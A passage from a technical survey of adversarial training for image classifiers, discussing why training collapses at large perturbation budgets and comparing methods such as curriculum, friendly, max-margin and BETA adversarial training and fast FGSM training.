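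Liu and colleagues found that smaller networks were more likely to have dead layers. On MNIST at a constant budget of 0.4, their networks with four and eight filters in the first layer failed to learn. Networks of the same sizes learned when the budget rose gradually, so good weights existed. Mądry and colleagues' smallest network was even narrower, and a dead layer would explain its collapse at 0.3 even if the network had enough capacity.

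A network can also become constant by shrinking its scores towards zero while its units stay active. The loss is ln K in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether any layer outputs zeros on every training image.

### Starting weights

Shaeiri and colleagues found one change that made training work at large budgets. They trained a network adversarially at a smaller budget, then started training at the larger budget from its final weights. The loss then fell within five passes through the data, both when the budget rose from 0.3 to 0.4 on MNIST and when it rose from 8/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Starting from a network trained only on clean images did not help, even though it already classified digits well.

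To explain this, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the loss along a straight line between the starting weights θ₀ and the final weights θ₁. Each point on the line is

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

with α running from 0 to 1. From a random start, the curve was convex (bowl-shaped) for ordinary training and for small budgets, but became non-convex as the budget grew. From the robust start, it was close to convex even at the larger budget. They also measured the loss at the old budget along this second line, and it stayed low all the way. Training seems to have searched only among weights that were already robust to the smaller budget, which would account for its speed.

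These plots are only suggestive, because a network has a very large number of weights, and a bump on one straight line does not block gradient descent if there is a way around it. The stronger evidence is that, at the same final budget, the loss fell from one starting point but not from the other.

Game theory can help describe where the failed runs end up. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* treats adversarial training as a two-player zero-sum game in which the adversary and the model take turns giving their best response. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its move alone, and in a local one, neither can gain by a small change. Shaeiri and colleagues found that the weights and the loss settled during training, and concluded that training reaches a local Nash equilibrium. A network with a dead layer is also at a local equilibrium once the layers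 above it have settled. The adversary cannot raise the loss by altering the image, because the output does not depend on the image, and no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Convergence is therefore little evidence that the solution is good.

Shaeiri and colleagues also prove that finding the best robust classifier is NP-hard in general, even for someone who knows the data distribution exactly. Their proof converts a hard graph problem into a classification problem in which every point has its own class. No fast method is likely to solve every such problem, but classifying digits or photographs may be much easier than this worst case.

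### Gradient scattering

Liu and colleagues have a second explanation of why the search is hard, which concerns how suddenly the gradient can change. Suppose that the loss on a fixed input is smooth. Let A be the fastest rate at which its gradient (with respect to the weights) changes as the weights change, and B the fastest rate at which this gradient changes as the input changes. Write L_ε for the average worst-case loss at budget ε. Their Proposition 2 states that for any two settings of the weights,

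‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

The first term shrinks to zero as the two settings of the weights approach each other, as in ordinary training, but the second term remains because each setting has its own worst input. Both worst inputs lie within ε of the original x, so they can be up to 2ε apart, and moving the input that far changes the gradient by up to 2εB. If a tiny change in the weights makes the worst input jump from one side of x to the other, the gradient jumps too. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering.

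The loss itself is continuous but has kinks, like the point of a V, where its slope jumps. In Liu and colleagues' one-parameter example, the slope at θ = 0 jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when ε is 0.6, and from −0.1 to 1.1 when ε is 1.2.

The full jump of 2εB is a worst case. The training loss averages over many examples, and usually only a few of them switch to a different worst input at any one setting of the weights. The constant classifier is an exception because all alterations are equally bad for it, so a small change in the weights can give every example a new worst input at once. The sharpest kinks are therefore likely to occur where a collapsed run ends.

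ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption because a ReLU has a corner at zero. Liu and colleagues extend the result to these networks by adding constants for the jumps in the gradient at the corners. The term 2εB remains, so a larger budget still allows larger jumps.

Their Theorem 2 works out the consequences for stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size of 1/(A√T), where T is the number of updates. Without an adversary, the gradients shrink to zero as T grows, so training approaches a point where no small change helps. With an adversary, the theorem only limits how often very long gradients occur. For γ of at least 2, it puts the probability of a gradient longer than γεB below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4). The last step of the proof actually yields a weaker bound, 4/(γ − 2)², which is 25% instead of 14% at γ = 6 and falls below 100% only when γ exceeds 4. The proof also approximates the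 length of the true gradient by the average length of the noisy gradient from a batch.

With either formula, the theorem allows large gradients to persist but doesn't require it, and the evidence that they do comes from experiments. Over the last 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, the normally trained network's gradients were almost zero, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients stayed large, and were larger for larger budgets. Liu and colleagues conclude that these networks' parameters were still bouncing around when training ended.

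Gradient descent can bounce around even a good solution. The function |θ| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, so gradient descent with a fixed step will hop back and forth across the minimum with gradients that never shrink. A smaller step brings it closer. These measurements also come from networks that had already left the initial plateau. Gradient scattering may well make the final weights worse, but it explains collapse less directly than small early gradients or dead layers do.

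### Sharp minima and shifting attacks

Liu and colleagues also measured how sharply the loss curves around the final weights. They used the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, whose largest eigenvalues give the curvature in the directions where the loss curves most. They estimated the top 20 eigenvalues for CIFAR-10 networks trained at different budgets and found that they rose with the budget. The eigenvalues still rose after they were divided by the typical size of the loss at random weights, so a difference in scale was not the cause.

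High curvature makes a given learning rate more likely to be too large. In a direction with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the distance grows at every step. Lowering the learning rate should therefore help, but Liu and colleagues report that tuning it did not make adversarial training easier.

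For a linear two-class model with weights of a fixed size, the curvature of the loss provably rises in every direction as the adversary's budget grows, as long as the model still classifies every altered example correctly. This happens because the logistic loss curves most where the margin is zero, and a larger budget brings every margin closer to zero.

According to Proposition 2, the gradient jumps because the worst input changes suddenly. To look for such changes directly, Liu and colleagues made two copies of a trained CIFAR-10 network and moved their weights by the same small amount in opposite directions. They ran PGD on both copies and compared the resulting alterations to the input by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two alterations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Moving the weights in a random direction left the robust error unchanged and the alterations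 very similar, but moving them along the direction of greatest curvature raised the robust error sharply and made the alterations much less similar.

This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show which came first. A move in the steepest direction changes the network's behaviour more than a random move does, so we should expect different attacks whatever makes that direction steep.

Adversarially trained solutions are also more isolated from each other. Between two normally trained networks, one can usually find a curved path through weight space along which the loss stays low. Liu and colleagues searched for such paths between pairs of adversarially trained networks by adjusting the curve to lower its average loss. At small budgets they found flat paths easily, but at larger budgets the best paths they found passed through weights with higher loss. If this also holds for poor solutions,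 a training run that settles in a poor region will have more trouble moving to a better one.

### Where Danskin's theorem fails

All of these runs used the standard update, which Danskin's theorem justifies if the attack finds the true maximum, that maximum is unique, and the gradient varies continuously. Neural networks can violate all three conditions.

PGD takes only a few steps, so it usually returns an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that this is good enough, because one can choose a smaller set of alterations S′ within which PGD's alteration is the worst, and apply the theorem to S′ instead. The update then makes progress against an adversary restricted to S′, but the loss at some other alteration in S may rise. Liang and colleagues warn that the update can be misleading if the attack is far from the maximum. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), the update can even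 be zero, because the loss is flat wherever the margin is above 1. If the attack stops at such a point, the network learns nothing from that example, even if another allowed alteration would cause an error.

A poor inner search can also make a failed run look like a success. At a budget of 0.5 on MNIST, where the adversary can turn every image grey, Shaeiri and colleagues' network seemed to reach 80% robust accuracy. A slower and longer PGD attack reduced this to 30%, and another variant of the attack reduced it to between 14% and 20%. Their network trained for 0.4 withstood the same kinds of stronger attack, so its low loss seems to be real.

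For some simple problems, adversarial training provably finds a good solution. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora study two-layer networks on linearly separable data. They replace the loss in the inner step with a lower bound on the number of errors. With this change, they prove that PGD converges, and they bound the number of training steps for any width and any starting weights. Narrow networks and random starting weights therefore do not by themselves make training fail, although ordinary PGD training uses a different inner loss and harder data.

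The most serious problem arises when several alterations tie for the highest loss. In an appendix to their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues stated that the gradient at any one of them, if it isn't zero, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues refuted this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) with a counterexample in which a step in that direction raises the worst-case loss at every learning rate.

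A lecture by one of the group, Cevher (2023), *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, gives a short counterexample in which the loss is θδ and the adversary chooses δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser because the loss is always zero. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update makes θ negative, which raises the worst-case loss.

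Since θ = 0 is already the minimum in that example, no step could have helped. With two parameters, the update can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Let the loss be θ₁ + 3δθ₂, so the worst case is θ₁ + 3|θ₂|. At θ = (0, 0), both δ = 1 and δ = −1 are maximisers. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is (1, 3), and a step with learning rate η leads to (−η, −3η). The worst-case loss there is −η + 9η = 8η, which is above the starting value of 0 for every η. Lowering θ₁ alone would have reduced the worst-case loss.

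Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses more than one maximiser. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* explains that DDi collects several adversarial examples for the same input, computes the loss gradient at each, and looks for the weighted average of these gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the two-parameter example, the gradients are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and their equal average is (1, 0). A step against this average correctly lowers θ₁ and leaves θ₂ unchanged.

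Exact ties may be rare in a trained network, but near-ties can cause the same problem. If θ₂ in the example is 0.01 instead of 0, δ = 1 is the only maximiser and Danskin's theorem applies. A step with a learning rate of 0.01 still raises the worst-case loss from 0.03 to 0.05, because it moves θ₂ past zero, where δ = −1 gives the higher loss. Near-ties seem to be common, since Mądry and colleagues' repeated PGD runs ended at very different alterations with almost the same loss. That result was reassuring about the inner search, but a single gradient is least reliable when such different alterations have nearly equal losses.

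With a constant classifier, every perturbation gives the same loss, so PGD has no gradient to follow and returns its random starting point. The first update away from the constant classifier is therefore the same as an update on inputs with random noise added. An untrained network is similar, since Liu and colleagues found that an attack at 8/255 raised its loss by only about 0.004.

One might therefore expect DDi to help most at the start of training. Latorre and colleagues found that robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster in the early stages, and that training was more stable than with PGD. But they report that PGD does better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling the signals inside a network, and that current theory can't explain why. Cevher remarks that in practice the lack of a guaranteed descent direction does not seem to matter.

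## The case for training on weaker or differently chosen attacks

If training collapses because gradient descent fails to find good weights, training on different inputs might help without changing the final budget. Standard adversarial training tries to find the altered input with the highest loss. Several research groups have argued that this is the wrong input to learn from. Some say it comes too early, before the network has learned what the classes look like. Others say it lies too far past the decision boundary (the surface in input space where the model's answer changes), or that a high loss is a poor sign of an error.

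### Weak attacks first

Curriculum learning means training on easy examples before hard ones. Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, used the number of PGD steps as the measure of difficulty. They believed that a network trained against a strong attack from the start overfits to that attack. Their k-step PGD moves each pixel by ε/k at a time, so the one-step version is FGSM. The basic method works like this:

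1. Train on unaltered images.
2. After each pass through the training data, test the network on held-out images. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands every version of the attack used so far.
3. When ten passes have brought no improvement, go back to the best weights and add one step to the attack.
4. Finish at a maximum number of steps, which is seven for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

With this basic version, a network could lose its robustness to weaker attacks as it trained on stronger ones. On SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers, a 50-layer residual network withstood six-step and seven-step PGD almost perfectly after the seven-step lesson, but its accuracy against six-step PGD was below 10% after the nine-step lesson. Cai and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, the usual term for later training that wipes out earlier learning. A network that was robust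 throughout the budget would have withstood the weaker attack too, so this one seems to have learned to withstand one particular version of the attack, much as in catastrophic overfitting.

Their solution is batch mixing. During the lesson with l steps, they divide each batch equally among attacks with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to l steps, so one eighth of the images in the seven-step lesson are unaltered. On CIFAR-10, this raised the residual network's accuracy against all attacks of up to seven steps from 67.48% to 73.36%. But its accuracy was only 2.85% under a wider test that included longer PGD runs. Batch mixing had fixed the forgetting, but the network still had almost no defence against attacks stronger than those it was trained on.

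Cai and colleagues then added quantisation, which rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before the network receives it. The full method scored 65.93% on the wider test, compared with 45.39% for standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 88.49%, about six points below ordinary training. The curriculum is unlikely to explain this gain in robustness, because without quantisation or batch mixing it scored 41.09%, which is worse than standard adversarial training. Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which makes gradients less useful to an attacker, and Cai and colleagues cite earlier work that easily broke quantisation when it was the only defence.

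Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, make a more modest case for weak early attacks, which is that they save computation. Their method starts with a few large PGD steps and moves steadily towards many small ones. If K_min and K_max are the smallest and largest numbers of steps, pass t out of T uses

K_min + (K_max − K_min) · t/T

steps, and the step size shrinks in proportion. They report similar or slightly better robustness in a third to a half of the usual time. This requires only that precise attacks are wasted on an untrained network, not that they harm it.

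### The first-order stationary condition

The number of steps is a crude measure of difficulty. Seven steps may find the worst alteration of one image and overshoot it on another. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed measuring directly how much the attack has left to gain. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at x′. Their first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is the number

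c(x′) = max over z within the budget of (z − x′)·g

This is the extra loss the adversary could gain by moving from x′ to the best allowed z if the loss were linear. The best z moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which gives a closed form:

c(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

In a two-pixel image with a budget of 0.3 and a gradient of (2, −1), suppose the attack has raised the first pixel by 0.3 and left the second alone. The first term is 0.9 and the second term is 0.6, so c is 0.3. The adversary would gain the same amount by lowering the second pixel by 0.3, which would bring c to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 if the gradient stayed the same.

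A value of zero means that, to first order, no small allowed change to the image would raise the loss. Either the gradient is zero, or every pixel with a nonzero gradient is already at the edge of the budget, on the side that raises the loss. Wang and colleagues treat zero as the sign of a fully converged attack, but c is also zero wherever the loss is flat. For a constant classifier, c is zero on every image, including unaltered ones.

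When they trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, c was much lower at pass 10 than at passes 60 and 100. They concluded that PGD finds strong attacks too easily at the start and that the network overfits to them. However, c is proportional to the size of the gradient, so it would also be low at pass 10 if the network still responded weakly to its input. A more direct test replaced PGD with the weaker FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes, and the network ended up more robust.

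Wang and colleagues' dynamic training makes the change gradual. At pass t, PGD stops working on an image once c falls below the threshold

c_t = max(c_max · (1 − t/T′), 0)

With their settings for CIFAR-10, c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100, the threshold is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at pass 50, and zero for the last 20 passes, so the network finishes training against ordinary ten-step PGD. If the network's output barely depends on the image, c starts near zero and the attack stops almost at once, so the network can learn from only slightly altered images until its gradients grow. That might help it leave the initial plateau, but the CIFAR-10 experiments used perturbations no larger than 8/255, a size at which standard training usually leaves the plateau anyway.

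On the eight-layer network, dynamic training raised clean accuracy from 66.31% to 72.17% and accuracy against 20-step PGD from 40.02% to 42.40%. Wang and colleagues also prove that training converges, meaning that the average squared gradient falls towards a floor set by the largest c they allow. Their proof assumes that the loss has a single, strongly curved peak within each image's budget. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose repeated PGD runs found many distant alterations with almost equally high loss.

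### Friendly adversarial training

Dynamic training eventually returns to the strongest attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that the strongest attack is a poor choice throughout training. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the model's answer has changed, and can move an altered cat image deep into the region the network classifies as dogs. The outer step must then get the network to classify these cats correctly without misclassifying the real dogs around them. Zhang and colleagues call this mixing of classes cross-over mixture.

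To show the mixing, they trained an eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes, first with clean images and then with altered ones as well, and projected the seventh layer's outputs onto a plane. The two classes formed separate groups on clean images but overlapped heavily after 20 steps of PGD, and much less when the attack stopped at the first error. This illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it, because the seventh layer feeds the final decision, so an attack that makes the network confidently wrong more or less has to mix the classes there. A person may still recognize the original class in the altered images, so this isn't the same problem as an alteration that changes the true class.

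Their method, friendly adversarial training, makes a small change to PGD:

1. Start from the image and check the network's answer before every step.
2. While the answer is correct, take ordinary PGD steps.
3. After the first wrong answer, take τ more steps and stop.
4. Stop after K steps in any case, and train on the result with the original label.

With K = 10 and τ = 1, an attack that first succeeds at step 3 ends at step 4. Setting τ = K restores ordinary PGD. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps to cause an error, so the attacks get harder without a preset schedule.

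The stopping rule approximates a different inner problem. Among all alterations within the budget that cause an error, the adversary should choose the one with the lowest loss:

minimise L(x′, y) subject to L(x′, y) − min over classes j of L(x′, j) ≥ ρ

The constraint requires the network to score some wrong class higher than the correct one by at least ρ, a small positive number. If no alteration satisfies it, the adversary maximises the loss as usual.

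This objective removes much of the incentive to collapse. The two-class model described earlier has an average loss of 0.77, worse than a constant model's, because it is confidently wrong on 11% of inputs under attack. If it classifies every unaltered input correctly, a friendly adversary can stop when the probability of the correct class has just dropped below one half, say to 0.49, which reduces the average loss to about 0.09.

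The same reasoning works for K classes. To make the model misclassify an image that it gets right, the adversary has to push the image across the decision boundary. At the boundary, the correct class ties for the highest probability, so its probability is at least 1/K and the loss is at most ln K. With a small ρ, only images that the model misclassifies without an attack can have a much higher loss than a constant prediction would give.

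Zhang and colleagues' results at large budgets fit this. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 0.03 to 0.15. Standard training largely failed above 0.06 (about 15/255), where its robust accuracy fell sharply. Friendly training continued to work at larger budgets, although the version with τ = 3 got worse above 0.09. Both methods did poorly at the larger budgets against Carlini and Wagner's attack, so friendly training's advantage depends partly on the attack used to test it.

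### The risk bound and the accuracy claim

Zhang and colleagues support the method with a bound on the adversarial risk, which is the probability that some allowed alteration causes an error:

risk ≤ E[L(x, y)] + E[L⋆]

If an error exists within the budget, L⋆ is ρ plus the lowest loss among the errors. Otherwise, it is the highest loss within the budget. The bound requires a loss of at least 1 on every error. Cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms satisfies this because the correct class has a probability of at most one half in any error. Each image that the adversary can cause to be misclassified then contributes at least 1 to the second term, so the bound would hold even without the first term.

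The bound is tighter than the usual one, which takes the highest loss whether or not the model is wrong. But minimising a tighter bound doesn't necessarily give a more robust model. The bound also depends on the adversary finding an error whenever one exists, and PGD with a limited number of steps sometimes misses one.

As Zhang and colleagues raised τ, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off after about two extra steps. They therefore recommend values from 0 to 3. The table shows their results for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, in percentages. They took the first three rows from earlier papers. The budgets are those used in training.

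| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Curriculum, 8/255 | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| Dynamic, 8/255 | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |
| Friendly, 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| Friendly, 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |

At 8/255, friendly training gained two points of clean accuracy over standard adversarial training with almost the same robustness. At 16/255, clean accuracy was roughly the same and accuracy against PGD was four points higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness need not compromise accuracy on natural images, but this is true only in comparison with standard adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached 95.2% with ordinary training, so a gap of about six points remains. The gains also need independent tests, since PGD is a questionable test of a network trained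 against a shortened PGD.

Friendly training can also be combined with TRADES. With a strong penalty on changes in the output, this raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60% but lowered accuracy against 20-step PGD from 56.61% to 55.98%, a trade-off that looks favourable.

### A separate budget for each image

In friendly training, the attack may use much less than the full budget on an image close to the decision boundary. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) had already made this an explicit rule in *MMA Training* by setting each image's budget to its current distance from the boundary, which is the size of the smallest alteration that causes an error.

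Their reason is that training with a fixed budget can lower the worst-case loss while bringing the nearest error closer. Suppose a model first errs when an image has moved by 2/255, and the budget is 8/255. An update might lower the highest loss within the budget from 5 to 4 but bring the nearest error in to 1/255, so that an attacker needs a smaller alteration. Ding and colleagues prove that if the budget, ε, is smaller than the distance to the nearest error, an update that lowers the worst-case loss raises a lower bound on that distance. If ε is larger, the update raises only an upper bound, and the distance itself may shrink. By contrast, lowering the loss at the nearest error pushes the boundary away, provided that the nearest error is unique and the step is small enough. This justification is separate from Danskin's theorem, which requires a set of allowed alterations that doesn't depend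 on the weights.

Their max-margin training follows these steps:

1. Store a budget for each training image, starting from a small value.
2. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, train on that image without an attack.
3. Otherwise, run PGD with the stored budget. Search along the line from the original image through the result for the point where the answer changes. Search further out if PGD failed, and closer in if it succeeded.
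4. Store the distance to that point as the image's new budget.
5. If the distance is below a cap, train on the altered image at that point. Include the loss on the clean image too, with half the weight.

The cap stops the method from putting effort into images already far from the boundary. The method includes the clean loss because, without it, the loss around each image became so flat that PGD could not easily find errors.

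Ding and colleagues treat the answer as changed when the probability of the correct class falls to one half. Every altered training image therefore has a loss of about 0.69, however many classes there are. With ten classes, a constant classifier has a loss of 2.30, so the network cannot lower its loss on these images by becoming constant.

On CIFAR-10, PGD training at a fixed 24/255 ended close to chance, with 10.90% clean accuracy and between 8% and 11% at every test budget. Max-margin training with a cap of 32/255 reached 84.36% clean accuracy and 47.18% robust accuracy at 8/255. This does not show that a network can meet the demand at 24/255, because a cap only limits how far the method tries to push the boundary. At 32/255, the max-margin network was right on only 0.81% of images. (Ding and colleagues also trained a network for 24/255 by gradually raising one budget for all images.)

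The results are closer at more ordinary budgets. PGD training at 8/255 gave 85.14% clean accuracy and 46.47% accuracy against attacks of the same size, almost the same as max-margin training. Against attacks of 16/255, the max-margin network scored 18.91% and this PGD network 12.33%. A network trained at 16/255 scored 22.73% against those attacks, but its clean accuracy was only 68.86%. TRADES beat max-margin training at 8/255 by almost six points.

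Ding and colleagues also measured how a fixed budget affects individual images by following 500 training images, this time with a limit on the Euclidean length of the alteration. After PGD training with a limit of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training. PGD training had moved some easy images much farther than 2.5 from the boundary but made little progress on many hard ones, which is consistent with the theory.

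*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) similarly argues that a radius of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. It sets the radius around each image so that everything inside belongs to the same class, and reports a better tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy than standard adversarial training. A smaller radius makes sense for images whose true class changes within 8/255, such as some low-contrast ones, because a model shouldn't keep the same label after the class has changed. But if an image is merely hard for the current network, a smaller radius leaves it vulnerable, because a real attacker can perturb every image by the same amount.

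### Aiming for errors instead of loss

A full-strength adversary may also be maximising the wrong quantity. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to giving both players the same loss. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the model's classification error. The model can safely minimise this bound because the error can't exceed it, but the adversary can raise the bound without causing an error. A 2025 thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, repeats this argument and still calls the usual approach fundamentally flawed.

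The earlier ten-class example showed an adversary missing an error in this way, and three classes are enough to show the remedy as well. Suppose that the budget allows two alterations of an image whose correct class is the first:

| Alteration | Class probabilities | Cross-entropy | Best wrong score minus correct score | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | 1.02 | −0.12 | No |
| B | 0.45, 0.55, 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Yes |

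An adversary that maximises cross-entropy picks A, so training never uses the error at B. Robey and colleagues instead have the adversary maximise the score difference in the fourth column. A positive difference is by definition an error, and if the largest difference within the budget is negative, no allowed alteration causes an error. An adversary that truly maximises this difference therefore finds an error whenever one exists within the budget. The difference also changes smoothly enough for gradient methods.

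With two classes, the two objectives always lead to the same alteration, because the loss rises exactly when the wrong class gains on the correct one. With more classes they can differ, but a correctly classified input cannot have a loss above ln K, where K is the number of classes. So if the highest loss within the budget is above ln K, the input that produces it must be misclassified. The mismatch therefore affects only images whose highest loss is at most ln K, which is more likely early in training, when the network's output is still close to constant.

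The game is no longer zero-sum, since the two players now optimise different quantities. Training proceeds as follows:

1. For each wrong class, search within the budget for the alteration that most raises that class's score relative to the correct one.
2. Keep the alteration with the largest difference.
3. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on that alteration.

Robey and colleagues call the search the Best Targeted Attack, or BETA. On ten classes, it runs nine searches per image where PGD runs one, so it is not a weakened adversary. In tests on nine leading CIFAR-10 models, with 30 steps per search, its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's. Unlike a friendly adversary, it also selects confident errors over narrow ones. Changing the adversary's objective in this way therefore does little to stop the loss from rising above ln K at large budgets.

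Robey and colleagues compared the method with standard PGD training at 8/255, using an 18-layer residual network and ten attack steps for both. They tested robustness with APGD, the self-tuning form of PGD in AutoAttack. At the best point in training, their network had 85.37% clean accuracy and 44.32% robust accuracy, and the standard network had 83.71% and 44.36%. With five steps, their network had 87.02% clean accuracy and 41.44% robust accuracy, and with 20 steps it had 82.11% and 45.27%. More attack steps lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, as in other forms of adversarial training.

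The clearest difference appeared late in training. Between its best and last checkpoints, the standard network's accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 46.74% to 39.90%, while the BETA-trained network's barely changed, from 45.67% to 45.39%. Robey and colleagues conclude that the mismatched loss causes robust overfitting. The result fits that explanation, but BETA also searches nine times as much. A control with nine ordinary PGD searches per image would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra searching.

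## The case for a strong adversary, and how weaker ones hold up under strong tests

The main objection to weak training attacks is that a network may learn to withstand only those attacks. The outer step lowers the loss on whatever inputs the attack returns. It can do this by making the network robust or by changing the loss surface so that the attack no longer finds harmful inputs. The second is harder to do against a stronger attack.

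### Label leaking

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against FGSM at 8/255. The network classified 55.2% of unaltered test images correctly and 99.1% of images altered by FGSM, so the attack raised its accuracy. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had reported this effect in 2016 and called it label leaking. The network's accuracy against seven-step PGD was 0.0%.

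FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on the label. A network that detects this pattern can use it to predict the label without recognising the object. A linear two-class model cannot exploit the pattern, because FGSM always finds the worst input for that model. When a network does exploit it, the loss rises close to the original image, then falls before the end of FGSM's single long step.

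Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 2 − 12u + 12u² in the direction FGSM chooses, where u is the distance from the image as a fraction of the budget. At the image, the margin is 2 and falling so steeply that a straight line from there would reach −10 at the edge of the budget. But the true margin at the edge is 2 again, so FGSM returns an input that the network classifies correctly, with a loss of 0.13. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches u = 0.5 after two steps. The margin there is −1, so the network misclassifies the input, with a loss of 1.31.

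The leaked label may not be the whole explanation. Wang and Zhang also trained a network on a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. This attack makes little use of the correct label, although the least likely class may still carry some information about it. The network scored 97.9% against FGSM but again 0.0% against seven-step PGD. Gradient masking requires only that the loss surface bend within the budget, whether or not the alteration reveals the label.

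When Wang and Zhang started FGSM from a random point within the budget, the problem disappeared. The network reached 89.8% clean accuracy and 42.9% accuracy against 20-step PGD. Their PGD-trained network reached 47.6% against the same attack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) studied the random start in more detail in *Fast is better than free*. Their attack is a single PGD step from a random point within the budget. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. The accuracies are percentages.

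| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12 |
| FGSM, no random start, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14 | 38.86 | 8 |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12 |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12 |
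| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |

The runs that ended at zero had been fairly robust earlier in training. Their accuracy against PGD then fell to 0% within a couple of passes through the data, while their accuracy against FGSM kept improving. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, accuracy against PGD falls to zero on the training images too, because the network has overfitted to the FGSM attack.

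Catastrophic overfitting doesn't show in the training loss, but a test that takes little compute can detect it. At the end of each pass, Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images. They stopped training when accuracy on that batch dropped suddenly, which meant that catastrophic overfitting had begun. The table shows that stopping preserves some robustness, though the resulting network is much worse than one that never overfits in this way.

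The successful runs might only appear robust because PGD, too, misses their errors. To check this, Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3 and tested them with exact formal verification, which can prove that no allowed alteration changes the answer. At a test budget of 0.1, the FGSM-trained network was provably right on 96.8% of digits and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%. Exact verification was too slow at 0.3 or for larger networks, but these results are strong evidence that one-step training can produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders need strong adversaries for testing but not for training.

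### The random start

Wong and colleagues suspected that the random start helps by making the training examples more varied. Without it, FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget, so the network never trains on smaller changes. In networks that failed, PGD's changes did tend to fall between zero and the full budget.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this idea by removing the variety from PGD. They ran ten-step PGD as usual, then pushed every pixel to the edge of the budget. The networks reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety does not seem to matter much.

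They argue that the random start helps because it makes the alteration smaller on average. With a budget of ε and a step size of α, the average squared change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

At ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255 this is 0.79ε², or a typical alteration of about 7/255. At α = 16/255 it is exactly ε², so the random start no longer shrinks the alteration. Wong and colleagues' run failed at this step size. A smaller alteration helps because the error in FGSM's linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance.

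If size is what matters, FGSM should work without a random start when its step is 7/255. With early stopping, this version reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 only from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

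### Local linearity

FGSM finds the exact worst alteration when the gradient of the loss is the same throughout the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the loss comes to this by taking the cosine between the gradient at an image x and the gradient at a random point x + η within the budget, then averaging over images. They call this average gradient alignment, and it equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget.

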